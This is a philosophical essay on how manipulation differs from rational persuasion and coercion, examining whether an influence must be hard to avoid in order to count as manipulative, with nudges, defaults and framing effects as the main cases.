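# Manipulation, persuasion and avoidability: whether an influence must be hard to avoid to count as manipulative

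## Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person believes, feels or does. Philosophers usually distinguish it from persuading someone with reasons and from forcing her with threats, but they disagree about how else to characterize it. Robert Noggle opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry he revised in March 2026, with a hypothetical case. Tonya plans to do one thing, and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried and failed to persuade her with reasons, and he is unwilling to use force. He might instead charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty about her preference, nag her, make her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk if she sticks to her plan.

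Irving, the influencer, tries to change a belief, feeling or choice of Tonya, the target. Noggle lists ten tactics, several with everyday names (guilt trip, peer pressure, gaslighting, emotional blackmail). He claims only that people could reasonably call each one manipulation, though some might disagree about a few, and details could change the verdict. For instance, if Tonya plans to do something seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate her by making her feel guilty about it.

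In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means something far more drastic. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes neuroscientists who steer a man by remote control through a chip they have secretly implanted in his brain. Irving's methods are ordinary manipulation, which philosophers seldom studied for its own sake until recently. It came up mainly where consent matters. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, but they agree much less about which ways of talking to a patient are manipulative. Critics of advertising, and later of online platforms, have made similar complaints and had the same difficulty agreeing on which practices are manipulative.

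### The two neighbours

Rational persuasion influences people by offering them reasons or evidence to weigh. Coercion influences them through threats or force that leave them no acceptable alternative. Todd illustrates the contrast with two people who want money from a woman called Valerie, neither of whom manipulates her. Rick, a charity worker, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Cody tells her to choose between her money and her life.

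Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, in which someone pushes or imprisons another person, from volitional coercion, in which the coercer arranges matters so that the victim must do something to escape a harm. The robber's threat is volitional because the victim still acts, by handing over the wallet. Many theorists have held that only threats can coerce in this way, since a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. This distinction requires a baseline for comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still frames the discussion, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Nozick used the baseline the slave would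 prefer, and so counted the proposal as a threat.

Joel Feinberg thought that even a real offer could coerce. In his example, a rich man will pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. He did not cause her predicament, yet she cannot accept what would happen if she refused. Writers who side with Feinberg therefore draw the border of coercion in a different place from those who side with Nozick, and this dispute affects any account that places manipulation just short of coercion.

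Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, use the term "demarcation problem" for the task of distinguishing manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. They find it unilluminating to define manipulation simply as any influence that is neither of these, partly because rational persuasion and coercion are themselves poorly understood.

Treating every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion as manipulation also includes too much. Someone who dresses well for a job interview does so to make an impression, but what he wears that day gives the interviewer very little reason to believe anything about what he is like on other days. His influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking raise a similar doubt, since they can influence smokers who learn nothing new from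 them.

Todd discusses a man who wears cologne on a date, and suggests two reasons why most people would not call this manipulation. The first is that the man uses no special knowledge of his date's situation or psychology. The second is that both of them know the rules of dating, so anyone who agrees to a date can expect such tactics and should have taken precautions against them. Todd offers both explanations tentatively and does not use either to define manipulation. The second is an early version of the idea that an influence may be innocent because its target had a fair chance to guard against it.

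On most accounts in the literature, an influence is manipulative because it tricks the target, pressures her, stays hidden from her or bypasses her reason. The avoidability criterion is a rival to these accounts, or sometimes an addition to them.

### Two questions, and why to keep them apart

Noggle writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a theory of manipulation should answer two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

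The answers constrain each other. If manipulation is defined as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then only rational persuasion, and perhaps some coercion, is ever legitimate, and the man in the good suit has done wrong. Few people would accept that, so either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong must be revised.

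Noggle also changes the original story to test the claim that manipulation is always wrong. Tonya is now a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who wants her to reveal where it is. If he gets her to tell him by playing on her guilt, he has manipulated her, but most people would think he was right to do so. One explanation is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it. The lives at stake outweigh that reason here, but Irving should still have used a non-manipulative method if one had been available. Another explanation is that manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning that it is presumed to be wrong, but the bomb cancels that presumption and no moral reason against the manipulation remains. Noggle finds a combination of the two views more plausible than either alone. On the combined view,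 misdirection in a game is not wrong at all, but in other situations there is a moral reason against manipulation, which other considerations may or may not outweigh.

Manipulation could be defined more simply as wrongful influence, or as wrongful influence other than coercion. Philosophers call this a moralized definition and usually compare it to defining murder as wrongful homicide. Most of them avoid it. Allen Wood objects, as Jongepier and Klenk explain, that it makes an ordinary kind of moral explanation uninformative. Calling a social media platform wrong because it is manipulative seems to explain something. But if "manipulative" already means "wrongfully influencing", the explanation is only that the platform is wrong because it influences people wrongly. Wood also describes a politician who could have had security guards remove a heckler but instead silences him by skilful manipulation.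 The audience might well applaud the politician.

There is a similar dispute over coercion. Kiener reports that defenders of moralized views count "Sleep with me or I will fire you" as coercive and "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" as not coercive, because only the first threat is illegitimate. Their opponents reply that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" also coerces the gunman, though legitimately. But these opponents often admit that their definition cannot by itself explain when coercion invalidates consent, and that explaining this requires a value judgement. Similarly, a non-moralized definition of manipulation can identify which influences are manipulative, but a further argument must show what is bad about them.

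A definition of manipulation can rest on a morally significant feature without being fully moralized. Deception is one such feature. A person can check whether it is present in a given case, and there are independent grounds for thinking it bad, so defining manipulation in terms of deception would partly explain why the word is a criticism. How easily a target can escape an influence seems to be another such feature. It is a fact about her situation that an observer could in principle establish before deciding whether anyone has done wrong, and it is easy to see why it might matter morally.

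### How philosophers test a definition

Most work on the identification question looks for necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one that a thing cannot do without. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, water and oxygen are necessary for human beings to exist, though having them does not make something human. A sufficient condition is enough on its own. Under the traditional definition of a Cockney, being born within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient for being one.

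In a definition, "only if" marks a necessary condition and "if" marks a sufficient one. On the standard logical account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So one influence that has a feature but is not manipulative is enough to show that the feature is not sufficient for manipulation, and one manipulative influence that lacks the feature is enough to show that it is not necessary.

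Harm to the target is not sufficient for manipulation, and it does not look necessary either. The proposal that an influence is manipulative if and only if it harms the target fits Iago, whose manipulation leads Othello to kill the wife he loves. But robbers also harm their victims, and they do so by coercion. Jongepier and Klenk mention the flattery and self-presentation of early courtship, which some writers call manipulative and which may leave both people happier. A defender of the proposal can reply, for example, that the flattery was in itself against the target's interest even though the relationship turned out well. Counterexamples in this field often leave room for such replies, and much of the argument is about whether a case shows what its inventor thinks it shows.

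A more general doubt about the method is that it relies on intuitions about cases, and the published intuitions are mostly those of philosophers from rich Western countries. The method also assumes that manipulation has a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that it has none, and that the word is associated with a loose collection of features, including deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Todd also thinks that a "family resemblance" view can seem particularly plausible. On this view, cases of manipulation are alike in overlapping ways without sharing one core property. If that is right, a feature could be neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation and still count as evidence that an influence is manipulative.

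### Nudges

Much of the recent argument about manipulation concerns nudges. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing options or much altering their costs. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. The term comes from Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), which introduces it with a fictional story in which Carolyn, who runs food services for a city's schools, discovers that rearranging the cafeteria displays can raise or lower how much of many foods the children eat by as much as 25 percent. Real cafeterias face the same problem, because something has to go at eye level, and whoever decides what goes there will influence what people eat.

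Thaler and Sunstein write that to count as a mere nudge, an intervention "must be easy and cheap to avoid". They concede in a footnote that moving candy to an obscure spot makes it slightly harder to choose, but they allow this as long as the added effort is small.

A surgeon's choice of words is harder to classify. She can tell a patient that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate, and both describe the same odds. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery substantially more attractive when the researchers gave the probability of living than when they gave the probability of dying.

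People who think a surgeon manipulates her patient when she picks the survival figure to get him to agree usually assume that the wording exploits a flaw in his reasoning. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* challenges that assumption by rejecting the idea that rational people must respond identically to logically equivalent statements. If the challenge succeeds, the experiment still shows that wording influences people, but not that they are making a mistake when they respond to it.

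Some defenders of nudges argue that because the surgeon has to mention one figure first, she cannot be manipulating anyone just by choosing which. Noggle replies with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers are bound to bump into each other, and he uses the crush to bump a rival for the job out of the door as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. The reply seems right, and it also shows that "unavoidable" is ambiguous. The surgeon may be unable to avoid influencing the patient in some way, since she must say something, but the patient could avoid this particular influence by asking for the other figure, if that occurred to him.

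### The avoidability criterion

Thaler and Sunstein use ease of avoidance to define a nudge. A natural extension is to use difficulty of avoidance to define manipulation, especially since coercion already involves the lack of an acceptable way out. Under the avoidability criterion, an influence is manipulative when its target cannot easily avoid it. The "when" can mean "only if", "if" or "to the degree that", and an author can accept one of these claims without accepting the others.

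There is reason to doubt that being hard to avoid is either sufficient or necessary for an influence to be manipulative. A clear-headed person may find a very good argument impossible to resist, but few would say that the argument manipulates her. And if Irving tries a clumsy guilt trip on Tonya, who sees it coming and easily shrugs it off, it still looks like an attempt at manipulation.

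## What it means for an influence to be avoidable

An influence is avoidable to the extent that its target can easily escape it. She can escape by staying away from it, by resisting it once she meets it, or by reversing what it led her to do. Many writers on nudges add that she must be able to notice an influence before she can do anything about it. Someone who calls an influence avoidable may therefore mean that its target can easily do any one of these four things, and she may be able to do some but not others.

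### A pre-ticked box and a nagging friend

Suppose a railway company sells tickets through a web page where a small pre-ticked box adds travel insurance to the order. Customers cannot stay away from the box, because every order goes through that page, and many will not notice it. But a customer who sees the box and does not want insurance can resist it very easily, by unticking it with one click. How easily a customer can reverse the purchase afterwards depends on the company, which might cancel the insurance on request or only for customers who write within a week.

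Now suppose that a friend keeps nagging the same customer to join his gym. She will almost certainly notice, but noticing does not help her much. She can avoid the nagging only by avoiding her friend, which she does not want to do. Saying no takes more effort each time, and after the tenth request she may join to get some peace. If she signs a twelve-month contract, she is stuck with it, whereas if she only agrees to a trial visit, she can decide not to go back.

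Whether the box or the friend is harder to avoid depends on what "avoid" means. If an avoidability criterion is based on noticing the influence, the box could count as manipulative and the friend could not. If it is based on resisting the influence, the reverse is true.

The literature on nudges doesn't define avoidability precisely. Thaler and Sunstein require nudges to be easy and cheap to avoid, but admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". Ease and cheapness are also separate requirements. Ending a subscription may take one phone call but incur a large exit fee, while turning down a slice of cake is free but can be very hard. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, write "avoidable (or resistible)", as if the two words were interchangeable. In a footnote, they report that Riccardo Rebonato would require nudges to be easily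 reversible instead of easily avoidable, and that Sunstein prefers avoidability. For a customer who never noticed a pre-ticked insurance box, being able to cancel next week is more useful than being able to untick the box easily.

### Saghai's account of easy resistance

Saghai's *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013) gave the most detailed analysis of what it takes to resist an influence easily. According to Thaler and Sunstein, nudges act on fast, automatic mental processes, so they work partly because people do not deliberate. Saghai wanted to answer the sceptical question of how people can easily resist such an influence.

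Saghai was defining nudges and did not claim that an influence is manipulative if it is hard to resist. But the connection is close enough that Wilkinson (2013) described Saghai's concern as "a question of manipulation" in *Thinking harder about nudges*, an editorial for the same journal issue.

A nudge has to preserve freedom of choice, and on Saghai's view an influence does so if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must preserve the choice set, meaning that the target keeps at least the options she had before. Second, it must be fully or substantially non-controlling. Saghai borrows a scale of control from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp. Coercion is at the fully controlling end, and rational persuasion is at the other because the person persuaded willingly accepts the reasons. Influences that use neither threats nor reasons lie in between, and some are mild enough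 to leave the target substantially in control.

To say which, Saghai writes A for the influencer, B for the target and φ for whatever A wants B to do. On his first definition, an influence counts as substantially non-controlling if, supposing that B had no wish to φ, she "could easily not φ". He tests for this by asking whether B can resist. An influence is resistible if B is able to oppose the pressure to φ when she does not want to φ, and it is easily resistible if she can oppose the pressure effortlessly. B has that ability when three things are true of her:

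1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the inclination that the influence has triggered.
3. Neither the influence nor her circumstances significantly undermine the relatively effortless use of these capacities.

The awareness requirement looks hard to meet when nobody announces the influence. Saghai replies that people have background processes that monitor what they are doing and alert them when it does not fit their aims. A diner who has firmly decided to eat pudding will probably notice herself reaching for the fruit instead. This monitoring works best for people whose preferences are strong and settled.

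Saghai regards the requirement about circumstances as the key one in practice. It rules out influences that reach people who are under time pressure, stressed, tired, anxious, distracted or deferring to an apparent authority, or that put them in such a state. His example is a television drug advertisement in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but not easily, because the pictures distract them from the warning.

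Putting healthy food at eye level passes the test, and so does giving patients a generic drug by default, provided that there is no penalty for choosing the brand name. Falsely suggesting to people that they loved asparagus as children, as researchers did in one experiment, fails it. The participants came to like asparagus more and were willing to pay more for it, and Saghai thinks that because of the deception they could not easily resist. He calls such an influence a "behavioural prod". Like a nudge, a prod acts on quick mental processes and leaves the options open, but it is substantially controlling.

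He is less consistent about a campaign that truthfully told students in Montana that 81 percent of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. He calls it a nudge at one point but omits it from his list of Thaler and Sunstein's examples that qualify. He argues that a misleading version would not qualify in any case, because students expect the authority addressing them to be truthful and so do not check the figure.

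### Objections and a revised definition

In a commentary published with Saghai's article, Alan Wertheimer objected to the condition about the choice set. Removing unimportant options can help people deliberate and may even make them freer, so it seems wrong to say that any reduction interferes with freedom of choice. In his reply, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, Saghai agreed and appealed to Joel Feinberg's idea of "fecund" options, which open up further options. Losing a choice of university closes off careers, unlike losing a few brands of toothpaste. This is a bigger concession than Saghai acknowledges, since the original condition required the choice set to be "unaltered or expanded" and made no exception for unimportant options.

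Welch (2013), in *Shifting the concept of nudge*, objected to the condition that B does not want to φ, because it seems to restrict nudges to influences that go against what the target wants. But Thaler and Sunstein intended many nudges as "libertarian paternalism", their name for helping people make choices that leave them better off by their own standards, without taking options away. On Welch's reading of Saghai, no nudge could be an example of libertarian paternalism.

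Saghai had distinguished between influences that counter what the target wants, those that facilitate something she already wants to do, and those that shape a preference where she had none. In the original article he said that the test of easy resistance does not apply to the shaping of new preferences, since someone who is indifferent between φ-ing and not φ-ing has no wish not to φ. That inference seems hasty, because the test is conditional, and we can still ask whether an indifferent person could easily have refused if she had wanted to. In the reply Saghai concedes to Welch that influences that shape new preferences may or may not be easy to resist. He does not concede the point about libertarian paternalism, which he thinks can still justify nudges that serve the target's own good and that she endorses, or would endorse if she were fully rational.

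According to Saghai, Welch also objected that the definition of easy resistibility is inconsistent with the definition of the ability to resist easily. The wording does differ, since one definition requires B to oppose the pressure "effortlessly" and the other requires only "relatively effortless" use of her capacities. The phrases "could easily not φ" and "could easily oppose the pressure to φ" also differ slightly in meaning. A person who was never tempted can easily not φ, though she has no pressure to oppose.

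Gerald Dworkin objected that talk of an ability obscures the difference between having a capacity and exercising it. A proofreader who can spot misprints may still miss one when nothing prompts her to look. Similarly, someone who hears a lie remains as intelligent and as capable of doubt as before, but the lie hides her reason to doubt it. So deception does not weaken the capacity to resist, though Dworkin allowed that it may undermine the exercise of that capacity. Saghai accepted both points and agreed that only evidence can settle whether people can easily resist a particular deception.

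In response to Welch and Dworkin, he redefined a substantially non-controlling influence as one for which "B can easily resist A's attempt to get her to φ". B can do this if and only if nothing in the influence or her circumstances weakens her capacities to oppose the pressure or significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of them. The new definition no longer mentions what B wants, so it applies to people who already want to φ and to people who do not care. It also covers both halves of Dworkin's distinction. It assumes that B has the capacities, which the original list explicitly required.

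Bovens, in *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, asks what it means to say that someone could not resist an advertisement for Coke even if she wanted to. If she wanted a Pepsi more, she would buy a Pepsi. Bovens concludes that the wanting must be of a higher order, meaning that she desires Coke, wishes she did not, and cannot act on that wish. He then imagines two campaigns for healthy eating. After the first, people who used to have a Big Mac for breakfast say they now lean towards yoghurt but could still manage the Big Mac. After the second, they say they could not bring themselves to eat one even if they wanted to. By Saghai's test, only the second campaign controls people, but Bovens cannot see what is wrong with it. He feels the same about a campaign after which parents who used to hit their children in a rage say they are no longer able to.

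This example is somewhat weaker once we distinguish resisting an influence from reversing its effects. People who can no longer face a Big Mac cannot easily undo what the campaign did to them, but that doesn't mean it was hard to resist when they first saw it. They might easily have thrown the leaflet away. Saghai's original definition invites confusion between the two because "could easily not φ" does not specify a time. Saghai answered Bovens on moral grounds, replying that he had never claimed a controlling influence is wrong because it controls people. He had claimed only that the degree of control is morally relevant, and more so for choices that matter to a self-determining life.

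Bovens also doubts that noticing is enough. He imagines a health minister who announces that the government will splice subliminal images into television programmes and publishes a list of which images appear in which shows. Viewers could find out what was acting on them, yet many would be upset if the images coaxed them into becoming organ donors. Bovens suspects the trouble is that viewers play no part in bringing about the change in themselves, whereas people in the cafeteria come to like healthy food through their own choices.

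Bovens's last objection concerned the deceptive cases. He argued that a person who is told she used to love asparagus can easily tell that someone is trying to influence her, even if she cannot tell that the story is false. Saghai disagreed, because the researchers had told the participants that the questionnaires were part of a study of food preferences and personality, precisely so that they would not suspect an attempt to change their tastes. Saghai is right about that experiment. But Bovens's more general point still holds, that a person may notice someone is trying to influence her without noticing how.

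### Whose ability, and how much effort

How easily a person can resist an influence depends on her weaknesses and on what she knows. Faden and Beauchamp accepted this, but for public policy they recommended asking how an average person would predictably react. Saghai similarly judges a policy by what one can expect of normal members of the group it affects. By this standard, misleading statistics might be easy to resist for an audience of mathematicians and hard for anyone else.

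Faden and Beauchamp treat the "average", "normal" and "reasonable" person as much the same, but these standards can give different verdicts. The average shopper may not read the small print, while a reasonable shopper arguably would. A standard of reasonableness requires something of the target, and Saghai moves towards one when he writes that people may be responsible for extra vigilance if they can realistically expect someone to try to weaken their resistance. Bovens proposed another standard, that anyone "watchful" should be able to unmask a nudge. De Marco and Douglas (2023) point out in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that he did not explain what makes a person watchful, though he suggested that ordinary people can choose to be so without training.

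Any standard based on a typical person can overlook people who are easier to influence. Saghai notes that a policy that merely nudges most people may have a much stronger effect on a more vulnerable group, and he holds health officials responsible for predictable effects of this kind. Bresciani and Zullo go further and argue that nudges can be criticized under the principle of equality because they affect people unequally.

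The average person is an especially poor guide to whether an influence is avoidable when the influencer has picked his target because she is not average. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, describes Betty, who has early cervical cancer and refuses surgery. She feels well, and a strong racial bias prevents her from trusting her doctor, who is black. In Kiener's fictional continuation of this real case, Betty also believes that white men from her religious community are almost infallible. The doctor knows this and sends a nurse who fits the description to tell her to take the medical evidence very seriously. Most patients could dismiss the nurse's remark, but Betty would believe almost anything he told her. It would be odd to call the influence easy to resist because other patients could have resisted it, when the doctor chose the nurse for the effect he would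 have on her. The average person may be the best standard available for a policy that affects thousands of strangers, but when an influence is aimed at one known person, her own abilities seem the right test.

The standard of effort is also unsettled, and Kiener finds two readings of "easy to resist" in the literature. On the resilience-based reading, an influence is easy to resist if its pressure is low enough that acting against it takes no special fortitude or mental effort. On the skill-based reading, it is easy to resist if doing so takes no special psychological skill. The two readings disagree about the nagging friend, since refusing him takes a good deal of fortitude but no expertise. They also disagree about a subliminal advertisement that exerts little felt pressure, if resisting it would take knowledge and techniques that few people have.

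Kiener's case of Alan shows how far judgements about the effort needed to resist an influence can diverge. Alan has argued in public that people have a duty to take part in medical research, though he hates medical procedures and has never taken part himself. A researcher, Carl, surprises him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan recognizes at once what Carl is doing but, under the studio lights and with the audience watching, agrees anyway. Kiener presents this as a case that can meet the usual conditions on permissible nudging, including that the influence is easy to resist, even though something seems wrong with the consent. On Saghai's account, the influence looks hard to resist, because he lists time pressure and stress among the circumstances that undermine resistance.

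Writers also disagree about how many nudges are easy to resist. Kiener counts Saghai among those who think at least some are, and lists Bovens, Hausman and Welch, and Wilkinson among the doubters.

### Whether a target must notice an influence to resist it

If people can resist only what they can notice, anyone who wants nudges to be easy to resist has a reason to want them to be transparent. De Marco and Douglas found this line of thought in many authors and set it out as an argument:

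1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if its target can easily become aware of it.
3. A target can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most authors accept only a milder version of the claim about permissibility, that there is a strong reason against a nudge that is hard to resist. But many accept the claim about awareness in full. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, for instance, finds it hard to see how people could easily avoid something they are unaware of. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff come close to stating the whole argument when they write, in their account of the debate, that a nudge must be transparent enough to be avoidable.

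The claim about transparency depends on what the word means, and De Marco and Douglas distinguish four meanings. A nudge might be transparent because the influencer could or would defend it in public, because he has disclosed it, because the target could easily become aware of it, or because she is aware of it. An influencer's willingness to defend a nudge doesn't help anyone notice it. Disclosure may help, but some people don't need it. Cass Sunstein, for example, would not need a sign to notice the nudge in a cafeteria with fruit at eye level. A target may also be able to notice a nudge that she has not yet noticed. That leaves the third meaning, that the target could easily become aware of the nudge, which makes the claim true more or less by definition.

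The argument therefore rests on the claim about awareness. De Marco and Douglas also ask here what the target has to be aware of. In a cafeteria, the target might need to be aware that the healthy food is at eye level, that its position affects what people choose, or that someone put it there to affect their choices. They argue that a person can easily resist a nudge without being able to notice either the effect or the intention.

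In the first example, a company's chief executive, Giovanni, wants employees to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and has secretly had them placed at eye level. Jacob, an employee, has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks past the snacks and takes something healthier. He has no idea that the placement might influence anyone. Yet it seems natural to say that he resisted the nudge without difficulty, even if he could not easily have found out about its possible influence.

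De Marco and Douglas add the case of Liliana because a critic might object that Jacob resisted nothing, since the snacks did not tempt him and he made no effort. Liliana is on a diet and is tempted, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and how one exception leads to another, and she leaves the unhealthy food behind. In De Marco and Douglas's shorter version, Giovanni goes to great lengths to hide his intentions, so she could not easily have discovered them. If Jacob's case does not count as resistance because he made no effort, and Liliana's does not count as easy because she made some, it is hard to think of anything that would count as easy resistance.

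Another critic might say that Liliana resisted her craving, not the nudge that strengthened it. De Marco and Douglas respond by changing the story so that she imagines the chocolate pudding as mud and the craving fades. She has now reversed the nudge's effect on her desires, still without knowing that anyone has nudged her.

One could also insist that resisting a nudge means intending to act against it, which requires knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas accept that this is one way to resist, but deny that it is the only one. If it were, they argue, ease of resistance would hardly matter morally. Suppose a cafeteria puts salad at eye level to promote healthy food, and a diner chooses the unhealthy dish she would have chosen anyway. The placement barely affected her, she found it very easy to act against, and her choice reflects her own values. On the strict definition, she could not easily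 have resisted the nudge, because she could not easily have learned of it. Yet few people would think that this gives anyone a strong reason not to put the salad there.

De Marco and Douglas conclude that a person resists a nudge if they encounter it and intentionally act, or refrain from acting, contrary to what the nudger intended. Merely failing to do what the nudger wanted is not enough, since a diner who is nudged towards a salad and dies of a stroke in front of it has not resisted the nudge. In their example of successful resistance, Joe is applying for a driving licence on a form that registers him as an organ donor unless he ticks a box. He thinks for a few seconds and ticks it.

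Joe's case shows that resisting an influence can still require some awareness. He has to see the box, though he does not need to know that defaults influence people or that someone chose this default on purpose. Likewise, a customer on the railway company's page can untick the insurance box without thinking about who put it there, but only if she sees it. De Marco and Douglas deny only that targets have to be able to notice the effect or the intention. Their examples also involve people who already have firm goals. Jacob can ignore the arrangement of the food because he knows what he wants to eat. For a person with no view about food or the organ register, learning that someone is steering her might make more difference.

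Jacob and Liliana count most clearly against Saghai's original list, which requires that the target be able to become aware of the pressure. His reply is easier to reconcile with them, and it describes Jacob fairly well. In it, Saghai says that a person can unconsciously recognize a conflict between their goal and their behaviour, and he compares this to the way people control themselves through habit.

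Defining resistance by the influencer's intention has its own problem, which De Marco explored in a blog post. Suppose a cafeteria manager misreads a memo and puts the salad at eye level because he thinks this will sell more chocolate pudding. A customer who buys pudding does what the manager wanted but goes against the actual effect of the placement, which is to promote the salad. If a manager had placed the salad by coin toss, there would be no intention to go against, but the placement would affect customers in the same way. De Marco suggests that resisting an influence differs from resisting someone's attempt to influence. He thinks resisting the attempt means acting against the intention behind it, and he leaves open what resisting the influence itself means.

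The weaker claim that transparency usually makes a nudge easier to resist could still be true, but De Marco and Douglas are not convinced. They imagine an employer who enrols staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them it did so to increase their savings. Some employees may take this as a recommendation from people who know more about pensions than they do, and the disclosure might then make it harder for them to opt out. But it is not obvious that these employees have become less able to resist. The disclosure has changed how many of them want to leave the scheme, and those who do can still use the same form as easily as before.

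## Strength of effect, and why it is not the same as avoidability

If disclosing a pension default leads fewer employees to leave the scheme, the default has become more effective, even though leaving takes no more effort than before. An influence can therefore affect more people without becoming harder for any of them to avoid. The reverse is also possible, and few experiments on persuasion and nudging can distinguish a stronger effect from one that is harder to avoid.

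### Measuring strength

The strength of an influence's effect is how much it changes the probability or content of beliefs and choices. For one person, it is the probability that she acts with the influence minus the probability that she would have acted without it. If Tonya has a 30 percent chance of changing her plan without Irving's guilt trip and a 45 percent chance with it, the guilt trip has an effect of 15 percentage points.

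Nobody can observe this difference directly, because on any one occasion Irving either tries the guilt trip or doesn't. Researchers therefore randomly assign many people to be exposed to an influence or not, then subtract the unexposed group's rate of acting from the exposed group's. The result estimates the influence's average effect across everyone, including people it did not affect or made less likely to act.

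Saghai's definition of a nudge requires this kind of strength. He calls "nudge" a "probabilistic success term", meaning that a nudge must raise the probability, judged in advance, that some members of a group will do something, or that one person will do it over time. If an arrangement of food changes nobody's chances of buying fruit, it is only an attempted nudge. The definition sets no upper limit on how much a nudge can raise the probability.

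The same effect can look large or small depending on how one reports it. Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, describes a drug that lowers a patient's risk of a disease from 2 percent to 1 percent. A doctor can truthfully say that it cuts the risk by half or by one percentage point, and the patient is more likely to take the drug if he hears the first. Anyone reporting on the power of advertising has the same choice.

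Effects on belief vary in size and duration. A speech might make a listener much more confident of a claim for one evening, while a rumour might make her slightly more confident of it for years. A lasting effect may still be easy to escape. Someone may keep a belief only because nothing prompts her to reconsider it, and she might drop it at once if she did. Duration is easy to confuse with avoidability because one way to escape an influence is to undo its result.

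### The same average from different influences

Suppose 10,000 people are offered an option that half of them would normally choose. An organization sends them all a message, and 5,200 choose the option instead of 5,000. The average effect is two percentage points.

Perhaps the message overpowered 200 people who would otherwise have refused, and had no effect on the other 9,800. Or perhaps everyone began with a 50 percent chance of making the choice, the message raised it to 52 percent, and each of them could easily have refused. Either way, the expected number of people who make the choice is 5,200. Someone who holds that an influence is manipulative if it is hard to resist would conclude that the message manipulated 200 people in the first case and nobody in the second.

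How many people an influence affects is also separate from how easily they can resist it. The 200 might have liked what the message offered, and could have declined without effort. A subliminal image might raise everyone's chance by only two points, a weak effect that none of them could prevent.

The average also doesn't show how many people moved in the opposite direction. If each person would have made a definite choice with the message and a definite choice without it, the message could have turned anywhere from 200 to 5,000 people towards the option. In the most extreme case, all 5,000 who would have refused now accept, and 4,800 who would have accepted now refuse. That extreme is unlikely, but smaller opposing shifts do occur. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) cites an experiment by Hersh and Schaffner in which political advertisements aimed at born-again Christians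 raised their support for a candidate but lowered support among other voters by a larger margin.

The railway company's insurance box shows that an influence can have a large effect and still be easy to resist. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 customers buy insurance when the box is empty, and 4,000 buy it when the company has ticked the box for them. This effect of 30 percentage points is fifteen times as large as the effect of the message, yet a customer who sees the box can untick it with one click. *Why Health-enhancing Nudges Fail* (Schramme, 2023) quotes Sunstein, who counts a default as a nudge "so long as you can easily opt out". Sunstein does not add that the default must leave most people's choices unchanged.

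Some of the 3,000 extra buyers may have left the tick in place because they took it for a recommendation, and others because they were mildly in favour of insurance but unwilling to spend time thinking about it. These customers could easily have opted out, unlike any who never saw the box. The company's sales figures do not show how many buyers belong to each group.

### Wertheimer's question to Saghai

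On Saghai's account, an influence is substantially non-controlling only if people can easily resist it. Wertheimer was not sure that such an influence could also be extremely effective. He asked, "Can an influence be both easily resistible and yet rarely resisted?" He thought that an influence people frequently resist is clearly non-controlling, but he doubted that we can infer from rare resistance that an influence is controlling. People might be able to resist it easily and virtually always choose not to.

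Saghai revised his definitions in reply to his commentators but did not answer this question directly. His account allows the answer to be yes, because it concerns what people are able to do, which often differs from what they actually do. If a bakery offers every customer a free loaf and 99 percent accept, the offer is extremely effective, even though any of those customers could have declined.

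Wertheimer's own example is an offer too good to refuse, which the recipient is glad to get. He suggests that such an offer may be hard to resist and therefore substantially controlling, and asks whether anything is wrong with it. "Hard to resist" could mean that the person has no good reason to refuse, or that she would struggle to refuse even if she had one. The free loaf is hard to resist only in the first sense, but Saghai's test concerns the second.

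A low rate of refusal can be evidence that people find it hard to refuse, but only if we also know how many wanted to. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 people go along with an influence and 500 refuse. If only those 500 wanted to refuse, they all managed it. If 3,000 wanted to, then 2,500 failed, and the influence was probably hard for them to resist.

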